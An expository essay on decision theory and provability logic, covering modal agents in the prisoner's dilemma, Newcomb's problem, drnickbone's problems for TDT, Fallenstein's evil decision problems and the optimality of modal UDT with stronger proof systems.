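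The players get 2 − ε each in this equilibrium, so cooperation does better than the pairs of fixed choices suggested. But two DefectBots are still in equilibrium at 1 each, and the better equilibrium doesn't single out a best agent, because FairBot, PrudentBot and CooperateBot all earn the same in it. If everyone submitted the same one of the three, the result would not be an equilibrium.

### The verdict on optimality

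Barasz and colleagues left the question open in 2014. They wrote that they had not ruled out a useful definition of optimality that matched their intuitions about correct decisions, and they listed finding one as their first open problem. They also suggested allowing agents to make statements about all opponents at once, which modal formulas can't express. Their example is an agent that cooperates with Y if some formal system proves that Y cooperates back and that Y is unexploitable, assuming that another system is consistent.

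Such an agent wouldn't need DefectBot as a test case. It would defect against CooperateBot, which any program can exploit, and against JustBot, which a program called FairBot-only exploits. A modal agent, however, has to treat JustBot and FairBot alike. The suggestion also doesn't remove the conflict between DefectBot and TrollBot or the one between KindBot and StrictBot, both of which affect every program.

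Arbital's entry on modal combat also describes a good notion of optimality as an open question. A later commenter on the entry judges that the evidence "points away from there being any deeply useful form of optimality" for these agents. The commenter gives no proof, but mentions having moved to logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them over time. They describe provability logic as more restrictive than logical inductors.

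LaVictoire and colleagues had already suggested that more realistic agents might have probabilistic beliefs and be uncertain about each other's code instead of reading it perfectly. In their version of the 2014 paper, they leave out the section on obstacles to optimality and argue only that PrudentBot's behaviour is more reasonable than FairBot's. According to the comment on Arbital's entry, modal combat still has a smaller role as a way to study and illustrate a few basic concepts in decision theory.

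## Does every decision theory also have a fair problem that it fails?

The opponents that rule out a best modal agent all respond to something other than the move an agent makes against them. TrollBot's move depends on how the agent treats DefectBot, and Opponent 2's depends on what PA can prove about the agent. One could blame the agents' failures on this and ask whether some decision theory is best when only the chosen action affects the outcome.

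This question is about an agent facing a decision problem without an opponent, as in LaVictoire's two universes. In 2012 the LessWrong user drnickbone argued that every decision theory fails some fair problem, meaning one in which the reward depends only on the action. Benja Fallenstein later proved this for modal decision theories.

### Newcomb's problem

Much of the debate about decision theories concerns Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced to his colleagues in 1969. A reliable predictor called Omega shows you two boxes. Box A contains $1,000. Box B contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only box B, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Omega has already filled the boxes when you choose to take only box B ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing").

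Causal decision theory (CDT) picks the action with the best effects. In Newcomb's problem, your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so CDT takes both and gets $1,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) treats a choice as settling the result of a calculation everywhere it is run, including inside Omega's prediction, so TDT takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, picks the output with the highest expected value across all the programs that might describe the agent's world, without first updating on what the agent has observed. It also takes only box B. According to the entry *updateless decision theory*, Dai offered UDT as something like a guess at TDT, because Yudkowsky was slow to publish the details.

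Slepnev wrote Newcomb's problem as a short program that calls the agent's program twice, once to decide what to put in box B and once to find out which boxes the agent takes. It pays $1,000,000 if the agent's program returns "one box" and $1,000 if it returns "two boxes". Nothing else about the agent's code affects the payment.

### Three problems for TDT

TDT and UDT were meant to earn more than CDT when someone can predict the agent. drnickbone's post *Problematic Problems for TDT* describes problems in which TDT earns less than CDT.

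The first, Discrimination, is openly unfair. Box A contains $1,000. Box B is empty if Omega detects that the agent is running TDT, and otherwise contains $1,000,000. A TDT agent gets at most $1,000, while any other agent can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. Omega penalizes TDT much as X's punisher penalizes X.

In Problem 1, Omega, who always tells the truth, announces that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only box B, and left it empty if the agent took both boxes. Box A contains $1,000 either way.

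A TDT agent reasons that it and the simulated agent will make the same choice. If both take two boxes, the real agent gets $1,000, and if both take only box B, it gets $1,000,000, so it takes only box B. A CDT agent takes both boxes. Any other agent can work out that the simulated TDT agent took only box B, which means box B is full, and so take both boxes too.

| | Takes | Gets |
|---|---|---|
| **TDT agent** | box B | $1,000,000 |
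| **Any other agent** | both boxes | $1,001,000 |

The difference is small, but drnickbone points out that box A could contain up to $1,000,000, which would give the other agents up to twice as much as TDT.

In Problem 2 there are ten boxes, and an agent may take only one. Omega has simulated a TDT agent many times and put $1,000,000 in the box that the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tie, Omega uses the one with the lowest number.

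A TDT agent's chance of winning equals the lowest probability it gives to any of the ten boxes, which can't exceed 10 per cent. It does best by picking each box with equal probability, which puts the money in box 1 and wins it $100,000 on average. Every other agent can work this out, take box 1 and get the full $1,000,000. Adding more boxes can make TDT's chance of winning as small as one likes.

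### Why the reward depends only on the action

drnickbone counts a problem as fair if the reward depends on what the agent chooses in that problem, and not on how it reached its choice or on what it would choose in other problems. Discrimination fails this test because Omega looks at the agent's theory. A one-agent version of TrollBot would fail it too, because the reward would depend on conduct elsewhere.

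Problems 1 and 2 pass. In Problem 1, box B holds $1,000,000 no matter who is choosing, because the simulated agent took one box. Anyone who takes only box B gets $1,000,000, and anyone who takes both gets $1,001,000. Omega never examines the agent making the real choice. TDT gets less because a TDT agent and the simulated agent carry out the same calculation from the same information, so the TDT agent can't take two boxes while the simulated agent takes one.

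Problem 1 doesn't put every theory at a disadvantage, though. If Omega simulates a CDT agent instead, that agent takes both boxes, so box B is empty for everyone. Every agent then takes both boxes and gets $1,000, so CDT does as well as any other theory. Problem 2 is more general, because Omega can simulate an agent with any theory and put the money in the box that agent is least likely to choose.

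It matters that Omega simulates one particular theory and not whichever agent is choosing. Suppose Omega instead simulates *you* and, of two boxes, puts $100 in the one your simulation doesn't take. Then every predictable agent gets nothing, so this result doesn't count against any one of them.

### Telling yourself apart from the simulation

One commenter on drnickbone's post imagined TDT-prime, which is TDT with an irrelevant difference that keeps it from being an exact copy of the simulated agent. TDT-prime could take both boxes in Problem 1 and get $1,001,000.

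drnickbone had two objections. Variants of TDT that regard their choices as unconnected would stop cooperating with one another in the prisoner's dilemma, and would end up like CliqueBots. And each variant would still have a problem of its own, in which Omega simulates that exact variant.

Another commenter answered the first objection with the example of two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that differ only in a comment containing their names. If Omega reveals that it simulated Alice, Alice has to take one box, but Bob can see that he is not the simulated program and take both. When Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma against each other, their situations are symmetric, so they can still conclude that they will make the same choice, and cooperate.

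The second objection stands, because Alice still gets $1,000 less than Bob. Omega can also make Bob take one box by revealing only that the simulated agent used TDT, because Bob then can't rule out that he is the simulation.

Switching theories doesn't help either. drnickbone asked whether a TDT agent that expected such problems would want to rewrite itself as a CDT agent. Someone replied that the simulated agent would make the same switch and take both boxes, so the real agent would get $1,000.

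In a later variant, Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, so it doesn't single out TDT. It then fills box B if the simulated agent took one box. The table shows an agent's average payoff, depending on its own choice and the choice of followers of the other theory.

| | Other theory takes box B | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Own theory takes box B** | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
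| **Own theory takes both** | $501,000 | $1,000 |

TDT takes box B and CDT takes both, so TDT averages $500,000 and CDT averages $501,000. (The comment that sets out this variant gives CDT $500,500, but box A pays $1,000 whichever way the coin lands.) Another commenter objected that CDT is making a mistake here that costs TDT more than it costs CDT. That seems right. Taking box B alone raises an agent's average by $499,000 whatever the other theory does, so TDT is doing as well as it can. CDT still gets more because TDT's choice fills the box for both of them half the time, while CDT's choice never fills it.

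### A formal version

Some readers doubted that Problem 1 made sense, because if Omega always tells the truth, it must have told the simulated agent that it had already simulated another one, and so on without end. One suggested fix was for Omega to say "either I have simulated a TDT agent, or you are that simulated agent". Others doubted that a verbal description could settle whether a problem that refers to its own solution exists. Someone pointed out in reply that nobody tells the agent its own output in advance, so given the agent's program, one can write a program for Omega and the boxes that finishes in finite time.

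Fallenstein's version removes the doubt for modal decision theories. Suppose an agent has m possible actions and there are n possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst.

- A *modal decision problem* is a list of formulas P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a). Here a stands for the list a₁, …, a_m, where aᵢ means that the agent takes action i, and Pⱼ(a) means that the j-th best outcome occurs.
- A *modal decision theory* is a list of formulas T₁(u), …, T_m(u). Here u stands for the list u₁, …, uₙ, where uⱼ means that the j-th best outcome occurs, and Tᵢ(u) means that the agent takes action i.

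Each list must provably contain exactly one true formula. The variables in a decision theory must all be inside boxes, because an agent can prove things about its world but can't run it as a program, since the world contains the agent. A decision problem may use the agent's action directly, since the world can run the agent.

To find what T does in P, we need a list A of statements about the agent's action such that, for every i,

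Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)).

This is circular, because the action depends on the outcome, which depends on the action. But every mention of the action on the right side of the equation is inside a box, so the fixed point theorem applies. *A primer on provability logic* states this theorem, which guarantees that such an equation has a solution, that a computer can find it, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. We can also find the solution by heights, as in a match between two agents.

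A problem is *provably extensional* if the following can be proved for any a and b:

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

Fallenstein's formal version of "fair" requires that two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. LaVictoire's universes don't meet this condition, because the outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent's action. An agent that always takes the rewarded action gets the good outcome. An agent that takes it exactly when PA is consistent also takes it, since PA is consistent, but PA can't prove that it does, so this agent gets the bad outcome.

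In an extensional problem, the outcome at each height can depend on the action at that height but not on the actions at lower heights. A problem whose formulas never put the agent's action inside a box is extensional.

### The evil problem

For any modal decision theory T with at least two actions and two outcomes, Fallenstein builds an *evil* decision problem:

P₁(a) = ¬(a ↔ B)

P₂(a) = (a ↔ B)

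Any lower outcomes have the formula ⊥ and never occur. B stands for the action T takes in this same problem. An agent that does what T does gets the second-best outcome, and an agent that does anything else gets the best. One commenter on drnickbone's post had similarly described his problems as a kind of anti-prisoner's dilemma in which a player wins only by playing differently from its opponent.

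B has to satisfy Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(B)), and the fixed point theorem guarantees that such a B exists. T's action always matches itself, so when T faces the problem, P₂ is true and P₁ is false at every height. B is therefore the action T takes when the second-best outcome is provably certain. The formula for B contains no variables, so the agent's action a appears only outside boxes, and the problem is provably extensional.

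T gets the second-best outcome. B is in fact one particular action, because every such formula settles to a constant value, so any theory that always takes a different action gets the best outcome. T could be any modal decision theory, so no modal decision theory does best in every extensional problem.

Unlike the punisher, an evil problem responds only to what an agent does, so T can't do better on it by adding a comment to its code. Any agent that takes T's action gets the second-best outcome, even if it uses a different theory.

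### Modal UDT with two actions

Modal UDT, Slepnev's formal version of updateless decision theory, goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through the actions in order and looks for a proof in PA that if it takes that action, it gets that outcome. It takes the first action for which it finds such a proof.

In its own evil problem with two actions and two outcomes, modal UDT searches for up to three proofs before it acts: first that action 1 leads to the best outcome, then that action 2 does, and then that action 1 leads to the second-best outcome. The last column of the table gives the outcome for a rival that always takes action 2.

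| Height | Modal UDT's action | Why | Modal UDT's outcome | Rival's outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | every box is true, so the first question gets a yes | second-best | best |
| 1 | 2 | action 1 got the second-best outcome at 0; action 2 has not been tried | second-best | second-best |
| 2 | 1 | neither action got the best outcome when tried; action 1 got the second-best | second-best | best |
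| every later height | 1 | the same reasons still apply | second-best | best |

Modal UDT makes its odd choice at height 1 because, in logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Modal UDT does not take action 2 at height 0, so the statement "if I take action 2, I get the best outcome" is true there. At height 1 only height 0 counts, so modal UDT has a "proof" that action 2 is best and takes it. From height 2 up, height 1 also counts, and there modal UDT took action 2 without getting the best outcome.

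So modal UDT actually takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while the rule "always take action 2" gets the best. Action 2 isn't better in itself. If modal UDT considered the actions in the opposite order, it would take action 2, and "always take action 1" would get the best outcome. Switching actions wouldn't help modal UDT, because B is defined as whatever modal UDT does.

### Can an agent escape by tossing a coin?

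A commenter on Fallenstein's result replied that the difficulty goes away if the agent can choose at random and the problem has no access to the random result. In the evil problem with two actions, suppose T tosses a fair coin. The simulated T tosses its own coin, so half the time the two choices differ and T gets the best outcome. Every other agent also gets it half the time, whatever it does, so T ties with all of them.

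Fallenstein's proof doesn't cover this case, because a formula can't choose at random, but drnickbone's Problem 2 does. In that problem, the placement of the money depends on the probabilities with which the TDT agent chooses each box, not on the result of a single random choice. If TDT picks every box with equal probability, it has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, while another agent that takes box 1 is certain to win.

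Some early commenters noticed a smaller remaining loophole. Problem 2 works only because Omega breaks ties predictably. If Omega picked at random among tied boxes, a TDT agent that chose each box with equal probability would win 10 per cent of the time, and so would everyone else. A slight change in the agent's probabilities can move the whole prize from one box to another, and the commenter on Fallenstein's result wondered whether such a sudden jump was necessary.

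Problem 1 shows that it isn't. Suppose a TDT agent takes box B alone with probability p and both boxes otherwise. The simulated agent does the same, so box B is full with probability p. The real agent always takes box B, and it also takes box A with probability 1 − p, so on average it gets

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p).

This rises smoothly with p to a maximum of $1,000,000 when p is 1. A CDT agent then gets $1,001,000. Randomising therefore lets a theory avoid failing the simplest evil problem, but it doesn't help TDT with Problem 1, where the prize has no sudden jumps as p changes.

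### Does the winner only compute for longer?

The same commenter proposed a weaker standard for a good decision theory: if a UDT agent learns what a competitor chooses, it should be able to do at least as well as that competitor in any extensional problem. A theory doesn't fail this standard merely because a rival did more calculation. In these problems, the commenter argued, a CDT agent has to work out what the UDT agent will do before it can choose, so it has to think for strictly longer, and an agent with eleven years to think can unsurprisingly beat one with ten. Once the UDT agent learns the CDT agent's choice, it can do just as well.

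This describes Problem 2 fairly well, since the winner has to work out that the money is in box 1. It doesn't describe Problem 1, where a CDT agent takes both boxes without knowing what is in box B, because box A adds $1,000 either way. It describes the modal version even less well, since the rival there always takes action 2 without proving anything. The commenter could fairly reply that whoever picked that rival either knew what modal UDT does or was lucky.

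Another weakness of the proposed standard is that a theory could meet it perfectly just by copying its competitor's action, because in an extensional problem the same action always gets the same outcome.

Another comment in the exchange describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the standard goes wrong. Box B contains $1,000,000 with a probability equal to the chance that a UDT agent takes one box *after learning that the CDT agent takes both*. The UDT agent can copy the CDT agent's choice, but then box B is empty and both agents get $1,000. If it takes box B alone, it gets $1,000,000 and the CDT agent gets $1,001,000.

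| UDT agent, told that CDT takes both | UDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Copies CDT and takes both** | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| **Takes box B alone** | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

A UDT agent that wants money takes box B alone and falls $1,000 short of the standard. Meeting the standard would cost it $999,000. The CDT agent's advantage can't come from extra knowledge, because the UDT agent knows exactly what the CDT agent will do.

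The commenter's idea fits the modal evil problem, where modal UDT could get the best outcome if it learned that its rival takes action 2. Fallenstein pursued a similar idea and showed that for each provably extensional problem, modal UDT does as well as possible once it has the right true axioms in addition to PA.

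## Can a decision theory be made optimal by letting it prove more?

Modal UDT gets the best available outcome on any single problem that PA can prove extensional, if its axioms are strong enough. But no fixed n makes PA+n strong enough for all such problems, and modal UDT can also fail on fair problems that PA cannot prove are fair.

### The algorithm

Modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in order and takes the first one for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". If it finds no such proof for any outcome, it takes a default action, such as action 1. Slepnev's original version collects all the provable statements of this form and then picks one with the best outcome, which is equivalent.

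Like other modal agents, modal UDT can't run on an ordinary computer. *From halting oracles to modal logic* therefore treats the agent as a program with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell whether a given program will ever stop. It then turns the program into a modal formula. Suppose a world pays 10 for action a and 5 for action b, and the agent takes a exactly when PA proves "if I take a, I get 10". Let p stand for "the agent takes a". The world pays 10 exactly when p is true, so the agent's rule becomes

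p ↔ □(p → p).

PA proves p → p for any p, so the agent takes a. With more actions and outcomes, the formula for an action lists every combination of successful and failed proof searches that leads the program to take it.

We can strengthen modal UDT without leaving modal logic. PA with an extra axiom φ proves a statement ψ exactly when PA alone proves φ → ψ, so we only need to replace each □ψ in modal UDT's formulas with □(φ → ψ). If φ is ¬□ⁿ⊥, we get modal UDT with PA+n.

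### A true axiom for each problem

In November 2014, Fallenstein proved that for every provably extensional problem there is a true axiom φ that makes modal UDT do as well on that problem as any agent can. According to *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein, Nate Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proved the first version during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI, for agents that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. They compared an agent with other agents, instead of asking what the same agent would have got from a different action, because that seemed easier.

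Let f(i) be the outcome that any agent gets by taking action i. The axiom φ gives the agent the facts it needs by stating that an agent that always takes action 1 gets f(1), an agent that always takes action 2 gets f(2), and so on. φ is true, but PA may not be able to prove it.

For example, suppose that action 1 earns a reward if PA is consistent and action 2 earns it if PA is inconsistent. Of the four statements that modal UDT checks, PA can prove only that action 2 earns no reward. Modal UDT acts on the first statement it can prove, so it takes action 2 and gets nothing. The axiom φ for this problem states that action 1 earns the reward and action 2 doesn't, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA. With this axiom, modal UDT proves that action 1 earns the reward, so it takes action 1.

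To prove the theorem, let j\* be the best outcome that any action leads to, and let i\* be the first action that leads to it. Every agent takes some action i and gets f(i), so no agent does better than j\*. We need to show that modal UDT takes i\*.

**PA+φ proves "if I take i\*, I get j\*".** The problem is provably extensional, so PA proves that if modal UDT takes i\*, it gets the same outcome as an agent that always takes i\*. By φ, that outcome is j\*. Modal UDT's search therefore stops at this statement, if not earlier.

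**PA+φ proves no statement that comes earlier in the search.** Suppose it did, and let the first such statement be "if I take i, I get j". Modal UDT then takes i. Because φ is true, PA+φ proves only truths, so modal UDT does get j. If j is better than j\*, this contradicts that no agent gets anything better than j\*. If j is j\*, then i is an action before i\* that also leads to j\*, which contradicts the choice of i\*.

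The second half of the argument rules out the failure that occurs at height 1 in modal UDT's own evil problem, where it acts on a misleading proof about an action that it doesn't take. Modal UDT takes the action in the first statement it proves. This makes the first half of that statement true, so the second half must be true as well. The argument works only if the axioms are true. In the example, PA together with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent proves that action 2 leads to a reward, so modal UDT takes action 2 and gets nothing.

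Paul Christiano suggested a stronger version, which Fallenstein also proved. On a provably extensional problem, Modal UDT does at least as well as a particular rival if Modal UDT's axioms are true and prove which action the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets. The axioms don't need to prove anything about the other actions. Modal UDT's search stops at the rival's action and outcome at the latest, and if it stops earlier, the outcome is at least as good. This makes precise the standard that a theory should do as well as any competitor whose choice it learns.

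### Consistency is enough

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the axiom doesn't have to be tailored to the problem, because PA+n works whenever n is large enough. This follows from evaluation by height, as explained in a comment on *Third-person counterfactuals*. The tailored axiom φ is a modal formula without variables, and every such formula has a constant truth value from some height N up. Since φ is true in reality, that value is true, so PA+N proves φ. PA+N therefore proves everything that PA+φ proves, and it still proves only truths, so both halves of the proof work for PA+N and for PA+n with any larger n.

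Every modal formula without variables settles. People working on modal agents first knew this as an unpublished folk theorem and later found it in the work of the logician George Boolos. The result also limits N. Each box can switch only once, so if the problem's formulas contain b boxes, PA+b is strong enough.

Heights also show how the stronger version finds the right action. Up to height n, modal UDT with PA+n has nothing to check, so it takes action 1. If action 1 doesn't get the best outcome at height n, modal UDT takes action 2 at height n+1. It has not taken action 2 at any height it checks, so "if I take action 2, I get the best outcome" still holds at all of those heights. It keeps trying one new action at each height until an action gets the best outcome. If none does, it settles on the first action that got the best result among those it tried.

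One trial per action is enough because the problem is provably extensional, which means an action's outcome at a given height doesn't depend on what the agent did at lower heights. From height N up, the outcome doesn't depend on the height either, so each trial gives the action's real outcome.

### Evil problems at every strength

An evil problem rewards any action except the one a particular theory takes in it. The next table shows how modal UDT with PA+2 does in the two-action evil problem built against plain modal UDT.

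| Height | Plain modal UDT's action | Action with PA+2 | Outcome with PA+2 | Why it takes this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | second-best | nothing to check |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | best | nothing to check |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | second-best | nothing to check |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | best | action 1 got the second-best outcome at 2; action 2 has not been tried |
| every later height | 1 | 2 | best | action 2 has got the best outcome each time |

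Modal UDT with PA+2 gets the best outcome, but it has its own evil problem. On that problem, it takes action 1 up to height 2, action 2 at height 3, and action 1 from height 4 on, and it gets the second-best outcome at every height. The rule "always take action 2" gets the best outcome.

More generally, modal UDT with PA+k does best in the evil problem of modal UDT with PA+n exactly when k is greater than n.

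| | Evil problem for PA | Evil problem for PA+1 | Evil problem for PA+2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Modal UDT with PA** | second-best | second-best | second-best |
| **Modal UDT with PA+1** | best | second-best | second-best |
| **Modal UDT with PA+2** | best | best | second-best |
| **Modal UDT with PA+3** | best | best | best |

When k is less than n, the weaker version tries action 2 at height k+1, gets the best outcome and keeps taking action 2. But at height n+1 the targeted theory also takes action 2, so action 2 gets only the second-best outcome. That one result refutes "if I take action 2, I get the best outcome", and the weaker version takes action 1 from then on.

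The theorem and the evil problems are therefore compatible, because they put "every" and "some" in a different order:

- For every provably extensional problem, there is some n such that modal UDT with PA+n does as well as any agent can.
- There is no n such that modal UDT with PA+n does as well as any agent can on every provably extensional problem.

For any finite list of problems, we can take the largest n that any of them requires. But the evil problems form an infinite list, and no n is large enough for all of them, just as no whole number is larger than all the others. FairBot has the same difficulty with the WaitFairBots.

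PA+ω, the system that includes every PA+n, proves the tailored axiom of every provably extensional problem, and it proves only truths. The proof of the theorem therefore applies to all these problems at once, so modal UDT with PA+ω does as well as any agent can on each of them. This doesn't contradict Fallenstein's result about evil problems, because modal UDT with PA+ω is not a modal decision theory, just as FairBot with PA+ω is not a modal agent. We can still build an evil problem in which it gets only the second-best outcome, but that problem can't be a modal decision problem, or the theorem would apply to it.

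### When Omega looks for a proof

The theorem doesn't cover problems in which the outcome depends on what PA can prove about the agent. LaVictoire's two universes show that no modal decision theory does best in all such problems. Newcomb's problem is one of them if Omega fills box B exactly when PA proves that you will take only that box.

Fallenstein and Soares tested this version by adding modal UDT to Barasz and Herreshoff's program for modal agents. The program showed that modal UDT takes whatever its default action is. This contradicted a proof they had worked out on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked it they found a mistake.

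We can see what goes wrong by looking at heights. The table assumes that modal UDT considers taking one box before taking both, and that box A contains the usual $1,000.

| Height | Modal UDT takes | Box B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | box B | full | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | both boxes | full | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | both boxes | empty | $1,000 |
| 3 | box B | empty | $0 |
| every later height | its default | empty | $1,000 or $0 |

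By height 4, each action has led to two different payoffs, so modal UDT can't prove that either action leads to a particular payoff. It took both boxes at height 1, so PA doesn't prove that it takes one box, and box B is empty whatever modal UDT's default action is. An agent that always takes one box gets $1,000,000. Letting modal UDT search for proofs in PA+n only delays the same sequence by n heights.

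### A fair problem that modal UDT fails

Omega's rule in that example isn't fair, because two agents that both take one box can get different amounts. Fallenstein also found a problem in which modal UDT does badly even though agents that take the same action always get the same outcome. It has three outcomes and two actions, safe and risky. The safe action always leads to the middle outcome. The risky action leads to the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent doesn't take it, and to the best outcome otherwise.

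The worst outcome never occurs in reality, because PA proves only truths and so never proves that an agent doesn't take the action it actually takes. Any agent that takes the risky action gets the best outcome. Unlike an evil problem, this problem doesn't involve any particular decision theory.

Suppose that modal UDT considers the risky action first.

| Height | Modal UDT's action | Outcome | Why |
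|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | risky | worst | every box is true, including "PA proves that it doesn't take the risky action" |
| 1 | safe | middle | the risky action got the worst outcome at 0; the safe action has not been tried |
| every later height | safe | middle | neither action got the best outcome; the safe action got the middle one |

Modal UDT takes the risky action only at height 0, where it gets the worst outcome. PA therefore proves that modal UDT gets the worst outcome if it takes the risky action, so modal UDT takes the safe action.

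The theorem doesn't apply, because PA can't prove that the problem is extensional. Fallenstein suspected this but hadn't proved it, and an example with two agents confirms it. One agent always takes the risky action, and the other takes it exactly when PA is consistent. At height 1, both take it. The first agent also takes it at height 0, so it gets the best outcome. The second plays safe at height 0, so at height 1 PA "proves" that it doesn't take the risky action, and it gets the worst outcome.

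Modal UDT with PA+1 solves this problem. It takes the risky action at heights 0 and 1, and at height 1 it gets the best outcome. Its later choices don't depend on what happened at height 0, so it keeps taking the risky action. Fallenstein points out that one could build a similar problem for each stronger system.

But a single problem can defeat all of them if we just change the order of the actions. Suppose modal UDT uses PA+n and considers the safe action first.

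| Height | Action of modal UDT with PA+n | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to n | safe | middle |
| n+1 | risky | worst |
| every later height | safe | middle |

Modal UDT first tries the risky action at height n+1. Because it took the safe action at every lower height, the statement "PA proves that modal UDT doesn't take the risky action" is true at height n+1, so modal UDT gets the worst outcome. It then goes back to the safe action. This happens for every n, so adding consistency axioms doesn't help. Each evil problem, by contrast, defeats modal UDT only up to a certain strength.

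Another true axiom, □□⊥ → □⊥, does help. It means "if PA proves that PA is inconsistent, then PA is inconsistent", and it is false at height 1 and true at every other height. With this axiom, modal UDT plays safe at height 0 and gets the worst outcome from the risky action at height 1, but it ignores that result because the axiom is false there. It takes the risky action again at height 2, gets the best outcome and continues to take it. So modal UDT can get the best outcome here, but it needs an axiom that makes it ignore the result at height 1, and simply making the proof system stronger doesn't do that.

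The problem also shows a weakness in another way of judging agents. *Third-person counterfactuals* compares an agent's action with its other possible actions instead of comparing the agent with other agents. Under its definition, an action leads to an outcome if PA proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this outcome" and doesn't prove that the agent won't take the action. Whenever every action leads to some outcome, modal UDT takes one that leads to the best of them. In the risky problem, the risky action leads to the worst outcome and the safe action to the middle one, so modal UDT counts as optimal. Intuitively, though, the risky action leads to the best outcome, so Fallenstein concludes that something is wrong with this way of working out what would have happened.

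### Raising the proof strength with each search

Ordinary modal UDT uses the same axioms for every search, so a later search can't rely on the earlier ones having failed. Escalating modal UDT uses PA+1 for its first search, PA+2 for its second and so on. Later searches can then prove that earlier ones found nothing, because their axioms imply that the earlier systems are consistent.

LaVictoire conjectured that, in simple problems where a predictor uses a much stronger system such as PA+100, the predictor would always predict this agent's action, and the agent would take the best action given that the predictor is right. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives a counterexample to each half. Both counterexamples have two actions, α and β, with the following payoffs.

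| | Agent takes α, and PA+100 proves that it takes β | Agent takes α, and PA+100 doesn't prove that it takes β | Agent takes β |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem 1** | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **Problem 2** | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The situation in the first column never arises in reality, since PA+100 proves only truths.

In Problem 1, the escalating agent first looks for a proof that α leads to 10. If it found one, it would take α, and PA+100 would have to prove that the agent takes β, which would be false. So the search fails. The agent can't prove that β leads to 10 or that α leads to 5 either, but it proves that β leads to 5, so it takes β and gets 5, the most it can get.

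However, PA+100 can't prove this. At heights up to 100, PA+100 has nothing to check, so it vacuously proves that the agent takes β, and α gets 10. The agent therefore takes α at every height up to 101 and β from height 102 up. PA+100 proves only what is true at every height from 100 up, and the agent takes α at heights 100 and 101, so only a stronger theory such as PA+102 proves that the agent takes β.

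Problem 2 is the risky problem with PA+100 in place of PA and α as the risky action. To take α, the escalating agent would have to prove that α leads to 10, which means proving that if it takes α, PA+100 doesn't prove that it takes β. Its first search uses only PA+1, which can't prove that PA+100 is consistent, so the search fails and the agent again takes β for 5. PA+100 does prove that the agent takes β, because the agent takes β at every height after the first few. An agent that always takes α gets 10.

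| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalating modal UDT** | 5 | 5 |
| **Always α** | 0 | 10 |
| **Always β** | 5 | 5 |

The escalating agent fails in Problem 2 because its proof strength rises by only one with each search, so it runs out of searches long before it reaches the predictor's strength. Modal UDT with PA+101 for every search would take α and get 10. Up to height 101 it would have nothing to check, so it would take α, and at height 101 the predictor could already see that it took α at height 100.

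*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests giving a predictor PA and all true statements up to some level of logical complexity, so that it is always right about modal UDT. Such a predictor could not be an ordinary program, since no program can list all of those truths.

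## Does it follow that no decision theory is the right one?

The evil problems show that every modal decision theory earns less than some rival in some problem, even when only the action affects the reward. Whether it follows that no decision theory is right depends on which of these claims one has in mind:

- No theory earns the most in every environment.
- No theory earns the most in every fair environment.
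- No theory is the correct account of rational choice.

It is easy to prove that no decision theory is best in every environment, since one can always imagine a world that penalizes the followers of a given theory, as Omega does in drnickbone's Discrimination problem. It is harder to prove that no theory is best in every fair environment. Fallenstein proved this for modal decision theories, counting a problem as fair if agents who take the same action get the same outcome, and drnickbone's examples support it for theories in general.

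Neither argument is about rationality, so reaching the claim about rational choice requires the added premise that the correct theory would earn at least as much as any rival in every fair environment. Philosophers were disputing the link between earnings and rationality decades before anyone built an evil problem.

### Why ain'cha rich?

One-boxers in Newcomb's problem usually leave far richer than two-boxers, so they like to ask: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?

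Evidential decision theory (EDT) agrees with the one-boxers because it picks the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz works through a case in which you are 95 per cent sure that the predictor is right. Taking only box B is then worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000.

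CDT says to take both boxes, and Schwarz gives a further argument for doing so. Suppose a friend has seen inside box B and will signal which choice would earn you more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. Since you already know what the advice will be, you may as well follow it even if there is no friend to give it.

Causalists say one-boxers end up richer because the predictor offered them more. A one-boxer with $1,000,000 turned down $1,001,000, while a two-boxer with $1,000 turned down nothing at all, in the literal sense that the other option was $0. Business-class passengers are likewise richer on average than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket won't make you rich. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave this kind of reply in 1978. Anyone who accepts it rejects the premise that the correct theory earns the most, so they won't count a problem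 in which CDT earns less than a rival as evidence that CDT is wrong.

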